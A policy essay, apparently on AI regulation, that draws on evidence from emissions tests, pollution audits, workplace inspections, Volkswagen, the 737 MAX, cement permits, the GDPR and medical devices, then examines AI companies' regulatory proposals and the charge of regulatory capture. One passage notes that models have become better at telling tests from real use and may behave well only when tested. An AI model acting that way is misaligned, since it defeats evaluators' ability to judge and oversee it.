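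Garages cluster in busy areas, and something else about those areas might explain the higher pass rates. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a city government or a power company. These garages have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Competition also made no difference to pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages. The researchers still do not claim to have proved that competition raises pass rates, because garages choose where to open.

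The effect of competition depended on how easy it was to cheat. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before the test, but this also resets some of the car's self-checks, which stay incomplete until the car has been driven for a while. New York allowed two incomplete checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000, but only one on newer cars. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate for the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points, but had almost no effect on the rate for newer ones.

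This is some of the most direct evidence that fear of losing customers makes firms cut corners, and it also suggests that a small improvement in a test can remove most of the effect. The state also had penalties, but few garages received them. In 2010, it carried out nearly 7,000 audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. The revocations and suspensions together equalled less than 2% of the garages in the study.

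New garages gave in to the pressure most. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate of established garages by 0.07 percentage points, and raised the rate of garages in their first year by a further 0.22 points. New garages without a rival nearby were stricter than established ones. Forty per cent of new garages closed within a year, so many of them were fighting to survive. If young AI companies respond the same way, a law that exempts small developers would leave out some of the companies under the most pressure.

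A garage in this market, however, corresponds to an evaluator, not a developer. The closest equivalent in AI would be a law that requires outside tests but lets each developer choose and pay the testing company.

### Who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired and paid private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Auditors often charged less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some took none.

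*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of an alternative, which the researchers ran with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They put 233 of 473 plants under new rules and left the rest under the old ones. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent experts repeated the measurements after a random 20% of visits. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

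Under the old rules, auditors typically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors under the new rules reported much more accurately and were about 80% less likely to say falsely that a plant complied. About six months after the last audit, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than plants under the old rules, by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much plants normally differ). They had therefore not just cleaned up for the auditor's visit.

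Both groups faced the same pollution limits and the same laws, so the difference in pollution came from changing whom the auditors had to please. This supports the claim that a rule can bind firms in practice, but only if someone reports honestly on whether they obey it. Because Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and the repeated measurements together, the trial cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. A regulator that copied only one of them might get a much smaller effect.

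The researchers also had retired officials inspect some plants more often, which raised the average from two inspections a year to four. The regulator cited these plants for more violations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. In their preliminary analysis, Duflo and colleagues suggest this is because several steps remain between an inspection and a penalty. The same four economists gave another reason in a 2018 paper, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The regulator already used its judgement to send inspectors to the plants it suspected of the worst pollution, so the additional random visits found few of the extreme offenders it was willing to punish.

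### What inspections achieve when penalties follow

Inspections have worked better in American workplaces, where an inspector who finds a hazard can start proceedings that lead to a fine. California's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the agency could have chosen but did not.

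After an inspection, injury rates fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The sample was small, so the true fall in injuries could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 18%. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost sales, cut jobs or went out of business more often, which is some evidence against the fear that safety rules drive firms from the market.

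Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that such inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, a figure that extrapolates well beyond the 409 workplaces studied. The comparison was also weakened because the researchers did not have the list from which the agency had drawn its random sample and had to select the comparison group themselves. The Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rated the evidence that inspections caused the improvement as "moderate" for this reason.

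The same three economists then studied a federal programme that used a lottery to choose which workplaces with high injury rates to inspect, which solved the problem of the missing list. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises the results for 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Workplaces selected by the lottery had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years, and those that inspectors visited had an estimated 4% fewer. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Nearly a quarter of the workplaces that the lottery passed over were inspected within the next three years anyway, so the study probably understates the difference between being inspected and never being inspected.

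*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), the published paper on the federal programme, reports that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 injuries, over five years. The Arnold Ventures summary gives a smaller effect of 0.8 injuries per inspection. An inspection cost the agency about $3,400, so it spent between $1,400 and $4,300 for each serious injury it prevented, not counting what employers spent on making workplaces safer. Johnson and colleagues calculate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where inspections help most.

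In a separate study, *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, Li and Singleton (2017) also found that inspections reduced injuries. The federal programme inspected workplaces whose past injury rate was above a cutoff, so they compared workplaces just above the cutoff with those just below it. They estimate that an inspection prevented 1.6 injuries per 100 full-time workers, counting those that kept people off work or moved them to lighter duties. The effect was clearest in manufacturing.

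All of these workplaces were already subject to the same safety law, whether or not an inspector came. The studies therefore measure the added effect of enforcement, not the effect of having the law at all. A fall of 3% to 9% is worth the cost, but it is far from an end to corner-cutting.

### Volkswagen and the honest carmakers

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the American emissions test for years because the company had installed software that recognised when a car was being tested and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. In September 2015, the Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused Volkswagen, and the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

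All carmakers in the United States had to meet the same limit, so the playing field was nominally level. A carmaker that met it honestly had to add expensive equipment or accept a car that was slower or used more fuel. Volkswagen avoided some of these drawbacks by cheating, and advertised its cars as "clean diesel". Mazda planned to sell a diesel car in America at the time but repeatedly postponed it because it could not meet the emissions limit with the performance it wanted. In the two-firm example based on Choi and colleagues' model, a developer that obeys a testing law while its competitor does not earns less than it would with no law. Honest carmakers may likewise have earned less than they would have without the emissions limit.

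Evidence of Volkswagen's fraud came from road tests rather than the official laboratory test. A research group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory. Under questioning, the company blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted the truth only after the EPA threatened not to approve its next year's models for sale.

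The scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion in fines, compensation and repairs. Penalties this large would have deterred almost any company that expected to be caught, but Volkswagen evidently did not expect to be. The economist Rüdiger Bachmann and his colleagues found that the scandal also reduced American sales of rival German car brands, just as Bhopal had damaged chemical companies that had nothing to do with it.

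The Volkswagen case is weaker evidence for a race to the bottom. The company wanted to become the world's largest carmaker and needed diesel cars that would sell in America, but little evidence suggests that it cheated because it thought others were cheating. Fiat Chrysler and Daimler did, however, later pay large American settlements over similar allegations.

### The 737 MAX

In the United States, an aircraft maker must prove to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a new model is safe before any airline may fly passengers in it. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX through this process in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people.

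Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to answer a competitor. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with much more efficient engines. The following summer, American Airlines, a longtime loyal Boeing customer, ordered hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but within weeks it decided to put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, because that would take less time.

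The new engines sat further forward and could push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down. The software relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings in both crashes. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the expense of retraining pilots in simulators. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX needed such training, so it had a direct financial reason to play down how much had changed.

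Investigators for the US House transportation committee concluded in September 2020 that competition with Airbus's A320neo had put Boeing staff working on the 737 MAX under pressure to save time and money. They also found that Boeing had withheld important information about MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, from the FAA and from pilots. The case closely matches the level-playing-field argument because a rival moved first and Boeing responded by shortening the work that would have revealed a danger.

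But a binding rule already in force did not prevent this. The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees check and approve work on its behalf, because they know the aircraft best and the agency has too few engineers to do it all. Those employees still depend on the manufacturer for their pay and promotion, much as the auditors in Gujarat depended on the factories. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of them said they had perceived undue pressure. Congress tightened the rules on such delegation in December 2020.

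Competition alone does not explain the crashes, because Airbus was competing just as directly with Boeing under a similar system of regulation, and the A320neo had no comparable disasters. Boeing's engineers also misjudged the risk by assuming that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure and correct it within seconds. The crashes and the grounding that followed cost the company more than $20 billion, so even a purely selfish company would have taken more care if it had understood the danger. Firms act on the risk they perceive, as in Han and colleagues' race model. A regulator that relies on a firm's own engineers may share their mistake.

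### Airlines after 1978

Airlines are an encouraging case for supporters of rules. Until 1978, the federal government controlled American airlines' fares and routes, which protected them from most price competition. The Airline Deregulation Act phased out those controls over the next few years but left the FAA's safety rules in place. New airlines entered the market, fares fell, and several established companies went bankrupt. Critics expected airlines to spend less on maintenance and training.

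The rate of fatal airline accidents continued to fall after deregulation. In a 1992 review, *Fear of Flying?*, the economist Nancy Rose found no evidence that deregulation had made flying more dangerous. The falling rate alone doesn't rule out harm, because accident rates had already been falling for decades as jets, radar and training improved, and they might have fallen faster without the new competition.

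In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Rose had earlier studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that they tended to have more accidents and incidents (less serious safety events) after a year of low profit margins. The connection was strongest among the smaller airlines. In 2005, Vijay Raghavan and Dawna Rhoades used more recent data and again found the connection mainly among small carriers. Financial pressure can therefore weaken safety even in a closely regulated industry, but here the effect was too small to reverse the long improvement.

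Researchers disagreed about whether airlines that entered the market after 1978 were less safe than established ones. Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler found no significant difference, while Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins found that passengers on new jet airlines faced a higher risk of death. Fatal jet crashes are so rare that one or two can change such a comparison. The best-known later case is ValuJet, a low-cost airline that began flying in 1993. One of its jets crashed in Florida in 1996, killing all 110 people on board, after a maintenance contractor had wrongly packed and labelled oxygen generators that caught fire. The FAA had known of problems at the airline but grounded it only after the crash.

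Airlines also have strong reasons of their own to be safe. A crash destroys an expensive aircraft, kills customers and crew, and frightens other customers away. Rules were therefore only part of the pressure on airlines. A driver with a dirty exhaust, by contrast, has almost no reason to care unless someone checks.

### How far AI is like these industries

Rules changed what firms did when the person checking had no reason to please the firm, when the check was hard to fool, and when a bad result led to a penalty quickly enough to matter. Weakness in one of these conditions could be enough to undo the others. In Gujarat's additional inspections, for example, the factories did not pay the inspectors, but few penalties followed. The industries that improved most did not necessarily have the strictest rules on paper, and Volkswagen and the Gujarat factories both faced demanding limits.

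AI developers are harder to check than factories. A device can measure how much of a gas a chimney emits, and the law can set a limit in the same units. No such unit exists for an AI model's ability to help someone build a weapon. Evaluators give the model tasks and judge its answers, and a more skilful team may find an ability that another team missed. A developer could therefore choose weak tests without breaking any rule, and an honest one could overlook a danger despite trying hard.

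AI tests can also go wrong in the way Volkswagen's did, without anyone intending it. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. A model that behaves well only when tested has much the same effect as Volkswagen's software, but its developer may not know. Regulators could prove fraud at Volkswagen because someone had written the code. With AI, they would often be unable to tell a dishonest developer from one that didn't know about the problem. Measuring behaviour in ordinary use, as the West Virginia engineers did on the road, would help in both cases.

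AI also lacks an accident record. Researchers could judge inspections because thousands of workplaces reported their injuries, and investigators found the fault in MCAS because two aircraft had crashed. No AI system has yet caused the kind of catastrophe that safety rules are mainly meant to prevent, so nobody can measure whether such events become rarer under a law, and a regulator cannot wait for one in order to learn from it.

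Rose faced a milder version of this difficulty, since fatal crashes are rare, and she used lesser incidents as well as accidents. AI has begun to produce incidents too, such as the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. These are useful for detecting weak security and poor supervision, but of little use for judging other dangers, such as AI help with biological weapons.

It also matters who is harmed. Buyers notice everyday faults, so AI developers have some of the self-interest that helped keep airlines safe. But most victims of the gravest AI risks would be neither the developer nor its customers, as with diesel exhaust. Evidence from airlines could therefore lead people to overestimate how well AI rules would work against those risks.

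One advantage in regulating AI is that there are far fewer companies to inspect than in most of these industries. New York has thousands of garages and Gujarat's regulator oversees about 20,000 plants, but only about a dozen companies train models near the frontier. A government could afford to place several full-time evaluators in each company, and could pay and assign them itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Finding enough qualified people would be harder, since most of them work for the developers. The FAA began relying on Boeing's engineers for the same reason. Independent evaluators would also need tests that can detect the danger.

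## Have rules entrenched large firms in other industries?

Much of the cost of independent checks is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If the required tests cost $10 million a year, a firm with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on them, while a firm with $100 million spends 10%. Many companies' profits are less than 10% of their revenue, so the smaller firm might close, sell itself to a larger one or never enter the market.

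The firms that remain may even gain. The table below uses a textbook model in which identical firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The rule raises each firm's fixed costs from $20 million to $30 million a year.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs per firm | $20 million | $30 million |
| Firms that can cover them | 6 | 4 |
| Each firm's profit before fixed costs | $20.4 million | $40 million |
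| Each firm's profit after fixed costs | $0.4 million | $10 million |

With two competitors gone, the other four can charge more. Their margin on each unit rises by 40%, and customers buy about 7% less. Customers lose about $47 million a year and the firms as a group gain about $38 million, a combined loss of roughly $10 million. If the tests prevent more than $10 million of external harm a year, the rule is still worth having, even though it concentrates the market and makes the surviving firms richer.

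The firms that remain gain only if others leave. A rule that cost each firm $300,000 a year would not drive any of the six out of this market, and all would earn less.

### Three accounts of why firms want rules

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually obtains regulation for its own benefit. A few firms can each gain enough from a favourable rule to organise for it, while millions of customers each lose too little to organise against it. One benefit an industry may seek is control over new entrants. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline fares and routes and had not let a new airline onto the main national routes since 1938. Congress later abolished those controls.

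In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. Suppose compliance costs each firm $10 million, and a large firm sells 100 million units while a small rival sells one million. The rule costs the large firm 10 cents per unit and the rival $10. If the price then rises by 50 cents because the rival produces less, the large firm gains 40 cents per unit, or $40 million. It gains even if the rival stays in business, and it avoids the losses it would suffer by cutting its own prices to drive the rival out.

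Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, was more interested in how such rules win political support. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) uses the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers benefit because they have no legal competition that day. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers can spend money on those who do.

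If Stigler is right, established firms as a group should prosper behind a barrier to entry. If Salop and Scheffman are right, some established firms will lose to others. Yandle's account suggests looking at a rule's details, because the moral advocates may care only that the rule exists, while the firms care how it works. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler described a case of this kind in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). Environmentalists and producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States both supported a rule that in effect made new power stations install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. Power stations could have cut their emissions by burning cleaner western coal, but the rule took away much of the reason to switch.

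Commentators have applied these ideas to Amodei's proposals. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls him both preacher and bootlegger, and a column in The New Indian Express reports sceptics' argument that compulsory certification would preserve the current hierarchy of developers. But a firm's motives don't determine a rule's effects. A rule can prevent harm even if bootleggers support it alongside Baptists, and it can keep newcomers out even if no firm asked for it.

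### Cement plants after 1990

Cement is heavy and cheap, so producers mostly sell it near the plant, and a typical local market in the United States has only four of them. In 1990, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require every plant to get an operating permit, which the industry expected to cost $5 million to $10 million. New plants, but not existing ones, also needed studies of their effects on local air and water, which cost another $5 million to $10 million.

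Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, used data on American cement plants from 1980 to 1999. Firms entered local markets 15 times before 1990 and four times afterwards. Ryan modelled how cement companies decide whether to enter, expand or leave, and used their choices to estimate the cost of entry. The average entry cost rose 22% after 1990, from about $183 million to $223 million, while the other costs did not change significantly.

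This increase of about $40 million is several times what the studies cost. Delay and doubts about future rules may explain part of the gap. But Ryan compared two periods and had no unaffected plants for comparison, so his estimate could also include the effects of anything else that discouraged new plants after 1990.

Ryan then simulated a typical market, with two established producers and two possible entrants, at the old and new entry costs. At the higher cost, the market had four producers about 40% less often. The price rose by about $1.44 a ton, or 2%, and customers lost $63 million in present value. The larger established producer's profits rose by 6%, or about $33 million, far more than the industry's estimate of what a permit cost. In a market where nobody had yet built a plant, the producers' total profits fell because every firm had to pay the higher entry cost. The rule therefore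 helped established producers, as Stigler's account would predict.

Ryan's estimates leave out the value of cleaner air. But the Environmental Protection Agency took 12 years to issue final limits for the new pollutants, and as far as Ryan knew, no company had changed its production process by 2009 because of the amendments. Any early improvement in the air therefore came mainly from lower cement production, which fell about 3% in the simulated market. The law deterred newcomers long before the part meant to clean up existing plants took effect.

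### Websites and their suppliers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data. The maximum fine is at least 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Most websites share visitors' data with outside vendors that sell advertising, measure traffic or host videos, and the law gave these websites a reason to use fewer vendors.

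For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site used. One week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%. Three quarters of this drop came within two days of the deadline, which makes an unrelated cause unlikely.

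Websites tended to keep the largest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase. Concentration rose whether or not a site asked visitors for consent, so the websites' choices, rather than their visitors', seem to have caused it.

Liability can entrench large firms in a different way from high fixed costs. A website that may be liable for what its vendors do with data has reason to choose a vendor with a large legal department and a well-known name. A small vendor could comply fully and still lose the customer, because the customer can't tell whether it complies.

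By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels, but concentration in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely, was still 6.3% higher. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until December 2020, and 21 of 30 national authorities said in a survey that they lacked the resources for their work. Websites may have brought vendors back when no penalties came. But vendor use had been growing for over a decade, so that trend may explain part of the recovery.

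Privacy improved somewhat at first, because fewer companies received data about each visitor. But more of that data went to the largest companies, and many sites started tracking visitors before getting their consent. If weak enforcement explains the recovery, it undid both the concentration and some of the privacy protection, and stricter enforcement might have made both last longer.

### Apps that disappeared

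*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, but these accounted for only 3.3% of total usage.

The fall in new apps probably mattered more. After adjusting for the time it takes to discover new apps, the researchers estimate that launches fell by 47%. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%. The similar declines suggest that developers could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, since otherwise they would have dropped mainly the ones that were going to fail. The loss of successful new apps left established apps with less competition.

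New apps also asked for less data. About 50% of those launched before the law requested at least one sensitive permission, such as access to contacts or location, compared with 44% of those launched afterwards. The share was already falling before the law, and after adjusting for that trend, Janßen and colleagues find a drop of only about two percentage points.

They could not compare affected apps with unaffected ones, because apps disappeared at similar rates in countries as distant as Japan and India. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, argue that Google removed many of the apps. In December 2017, it had announced technical requirements that outdated apps would fail. On 29 March 2018, eight weeks before the law took effect, Google's store lost 116,654 apps in a single day. Thousands of developers reacting separately to a new law would be unlikely to all leave on the same day, but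 Google could easily have removed that many apps at once. By contrast, the number of apps in Apple's store stayed almost constant in the first half of 2018.

This objection is convincing for the apps that disappeared but less so for the drop in new ones. According to Janßen and colleagues, launches also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's clear-out had no effect. In their 2019 survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in 11 had decided not to launch one that was ready. The survey excluded any developers who had already given up. So the law probably did reduce entry, though perhaps by less than the headline figure of 47%.

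### Approval for medical devices

In the United States, a company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a high-risk medical device, such as a heart valve, is safe and effective before selling it. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2016) found that the agency took 34% (7.2 months) longer to approve the first device of a new type than the first competing device that followed.

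Fierce Biotech's *Study* reports Stern's estimate that such a delay costs $6.7 million, on top of the average $94 million needed to bring a high-risk device to market. Unlisted companies with revenue under $500 million made 14% of the follow-on devices but only 7% of the new types. Small companies may find it harder to pay their staff during a long review. They may also produce fewer new types of device for reasons unrelated to the FDA, such as the cost of the research.

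The delay burdens pioneers rather than newcomers in general. The first company has to wait while the regulator learns how to judge the technology, and its competitors benefit from what the regulator has learned. This reduces the first-mover advantage, and in the race models a smaller advantage makes developers more careful. But a large company can bear the loss more easily than a small one, so the delay may also leave new types of product to established firms.

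Stern found that the FDA approved a type of device faster once it had published guidelines on what it expected from that type. The novelty of the technology made little difference to approval times. The agency can therefore reduce the delay without accepting weaker evidence.

Stern's figures can't show whether the longer reviews protected patients, because she compared only devices that the agency approved and that were not later withdrawn for safety reasons. Any dangerous device that a longer review kept off the market would be missing from her comparison.

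*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) examined both competition and safety by comparing established types of medical device for which the FDA had relaxed its rules with others for which it had not. Where the rules became lighter, more firms entered, prices of medical procedures fell, and small and inexperienced firms increased their innovation most. Severe adverse events did not become more common, and they became rarer for mature technologies and where firms faced more liability.

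For these devices, the old approval process had kept small firms out without making patients noticeably safer. The result may not carry over to new technologies, whose dangers nobody has yet seen. In a presentation of the study, Rogers says the case for requiring approval before sale is compelling for radical, high-risk products but less clear for established ones.

Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, found evidence in favour of stricter testing. They compared medical devices under European rules and the more demanding American ones, and concluded that the additional tests gave buyers valuable information. They weighed this benefit against the delays to new products and the higher cost of entry that testing causes.

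### Rules that help unknown firms

A buyer who can't judge a product has to rely on the seller's reputation. Suppose a hospital would pay $100 for a safe device and nothing for an unsafe one. It thinks a famous company's device is 95% likely to be safe and a start-up's 60%, so it offers $95 and $60. If both devices pass a test that the hospital trusts completely, it will pay $100 for either. The famous company gains $5 per device and the start-up $40. If the test costs each company $10 million, the start-up is better off once it sells more than 250,000 devices.

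Since 1998, Los Angeles County has required restaurants to display the hygiene grade they receive from county inspectors. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hygiene scores rose and that customers began to favour the cleaner restaurants. They also found that chains had been cleaner than independent restaurants before the grades appeared, presumably because they had a brand to protect. An independent restaurant with an A on the door can reassure strangers without a famous name. Because the county does the inspecting, the restaurant doesn't have to hire an expert to prove that it is clean.

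Private suppliers can also lower small firms' compliance costs. Johnson and colleagues found that websites' use of privacy-tool vendors more than doubled after the GDPR. A website that buys a ready-made consent form shares the cost of designing it with the vendor's other customers.

Unclear rules can even favour small firms over large ones and reduce safety. In *Stuck in translation*, an interview study of digital health, some participants said that pharmaceutical companies held back because they were unsure which rules applied. Start-ups often launched products without contacting a regulator. Uncertain rules in that market put the more cautious companies at a disadvantage, which is the problem that supporters of the level-playing-field argument expect a law to solve.

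### Exempting small firms

Lawmakers often protect small firms by exempting them from rules, but a firm that grows past the limit faces all the costs at once. Suppose each employee adds $10,000 to annual profit and a law imposes duties costing $100,000 a year on any firm with 50 or more employees. A firm with 49 employees makes $490,000. If it grows to 55, it makes $550,000 but pays $100,000, which leaves $450,000. Growing increases its profit only if it reaches at least 60 employees.

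French employers face a threshold of this kind at 50 employees, when they must take on many new duties, including setting up a works council and preparing a formal plan for large redundancies. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms between 1995 and 2007. They found far more firms just below the threshold than just above it. In one year, 416 manufacturers reported exactly 49 employees and only 160 reported 50.

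The three economists estimate that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would. They put the total cost to the economy at 3.4% of national income, or 1.3% if wages could have fallen freely. These figures depend on their model and leave out any direct benefit of the duties to employees. Small firms benefited most, while workers and, to a lesser extent, large firms lost. The exemption therefore prevented the usual kind of entrenchment but discouraged productive small firms from growing into serious competitors.

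Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and Vladimir Pecheu later argued that many of the firms reporting 49 employees had understated their workforce. If so, the threshold held back growth less than it appears to, but more firms were avoiding the law.

Small firms can cause harm too, which is another drawback of exempting them from a safety rule. The FDA charges smaller companies less to review a medical device but still requires them to show that it is safe. Companies with sales of up to $100 million pay a reduced fee, and those with sales of up to $30 million pay nothing for their first high-risk application. A regulator can also phase in duties as a firm grows, so that no single new employee or customer triggers all of them.

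### What makes entrenchment likely

A fixed compliance cost does most to keep firms out when it is large relative to the other costs of competing. A $10 million test would add 10% to the cost of an AI model that took $100 million to train, but it would raise the cost of adapting an existing model from $1 million to $11 million. Start-ups may also have to pay for knowledge that established companies already have. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* identifies a lack of regulatory knowledge as an obstacle to entering the medical software market, especially for start-ups.

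Slow approval favours companies that have other products to sell while they wait. A start-up with no revenue that spends $3 million a month needs another $21.6 million to survive a delay of 7.2 months. A patent's term begins when the inventor applies for it, so each month of assessment also leaves one month less to sell the device without imitators. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a 2026 economic model in which a three-year patent extension for the highest-risk devices would increase efforts to develop products for Europe by about 13%.

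Established firms also gain when a rule requires the methods they already use. In 2007, the toy company Mattel recalled millions of toys, many of them because of lead paint. Congress responded by requiring that independent laboratories test children's products. Small toymakers had to pay outside laboratories, but the regulator allowed Mattel to use several of its own if management could not influence the results. A company large enough to own laboratories could therefore comply more cheaply than competitors that had never sold a dangerous toy. Safety seems to have improved, since American toy recalls fell from 172 in fiscal year 2008 to 34 in 2011. Congress made testing easier for very small manufacturers in 2011.

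Rules protect existing firms most directly when they exempt products already on the market. Since 1977, the Clean Air Act has required costly permits for building a new plant or substantially modifying an old one. Ryan notes that this requirement probably made entry into the cement industry more expensive even before the 1990 amendments. It also gives owners a reason to keep an old, dirty plant running, because a cleaner replacement would have to meet the stricter rules. An AI law that applied only to models released after a certain date would similarly favour developers that already had capable models on sale.

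Such exemptions can leave the public less safe as well. In the United States, companies can sell many medical devices without new clinical trials if they show that the devices are substantially equivalent to ones already on the market. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, began selling a metal hip implant this way in 2005. It recalled the implant in 2010, after data from Britain showed that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years.

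## Are the AI companies that ask for rules protecting themselves?

The American toy-testing law's rule on who could own an approved laboratory favoured Mattel over small toymakers. Whether an AI law would favour the companies that ask for it depends on similar details, such as which developers it covers and who checks them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published proposals specific enough to examine.

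### What the companies have asked for

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework in June. The framework would impose duties only on developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer makes) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

These developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would publish a risk report every six months, and an independent evaluator would review it. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic also wants a way to block or deter the release of dangerous models, but it leaves the method open. One option would require the agency to go to court first. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an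 essay that accompanied the framework, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and says the government should be able to stop or reverse a release.

In his September essay, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries and, if possible, coordination with authoritarian governments. On 30 November he turned to legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes his five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

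1. Companies assess the risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it.
2. A government agency, or a body it licenses, tests and audits the models. The authorities can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Each company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next one. An agency can extend the wait.
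5. Safety standards rise with capability, and the authorities can stop the training or use of a model that falls short.

OpenAI's first proposal was milder. Its June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), proposed that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) eventually evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model, and if it missed its deadline the developer could release the model anyway. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer (Lehane, 2026), called for mandatory national rules and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Lehane wanted the rules to cover only a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories.

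### The charge of building a moat

In October 2025, long before these proposals, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). In August 2026 he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in Fortune that plenty of industries thrive despite safety rules.

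Sacks responded to the November essay by arguing, in a post quoted by VandeHei and Allen, that large laboratories can absorb fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the makers of many small custom models can't. The investment firm a16z similarly says state AI laws could make it harder for start-ups to keep up with larger companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects that if rules applied only to frontier laboratories, the incumbents could write them and then, in Freedom Bunker's summary, "close the club".

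Critics also distrust the evaluators. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, reports that Amodei named METR as a suitable evaluator and that METR receives part of its money from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. If the law gave such evaluators power over every developer, Anthropic's rivals would have to open their offices to people with ties to Anthropic.

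The American Conservative also accuses the companies of forming a cartel. It compares them to American railways, which lobbied for a requirement to publish their rates. Published rates stopped members of a price-fixing agreement from secretly offering discounts. Similarly, embedded evaluators could show each AI company whether the others were keeping to an agreement to slow down. The companies could then spend less on training without fear that a rival would overtake them.

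### The charge of asking for too little

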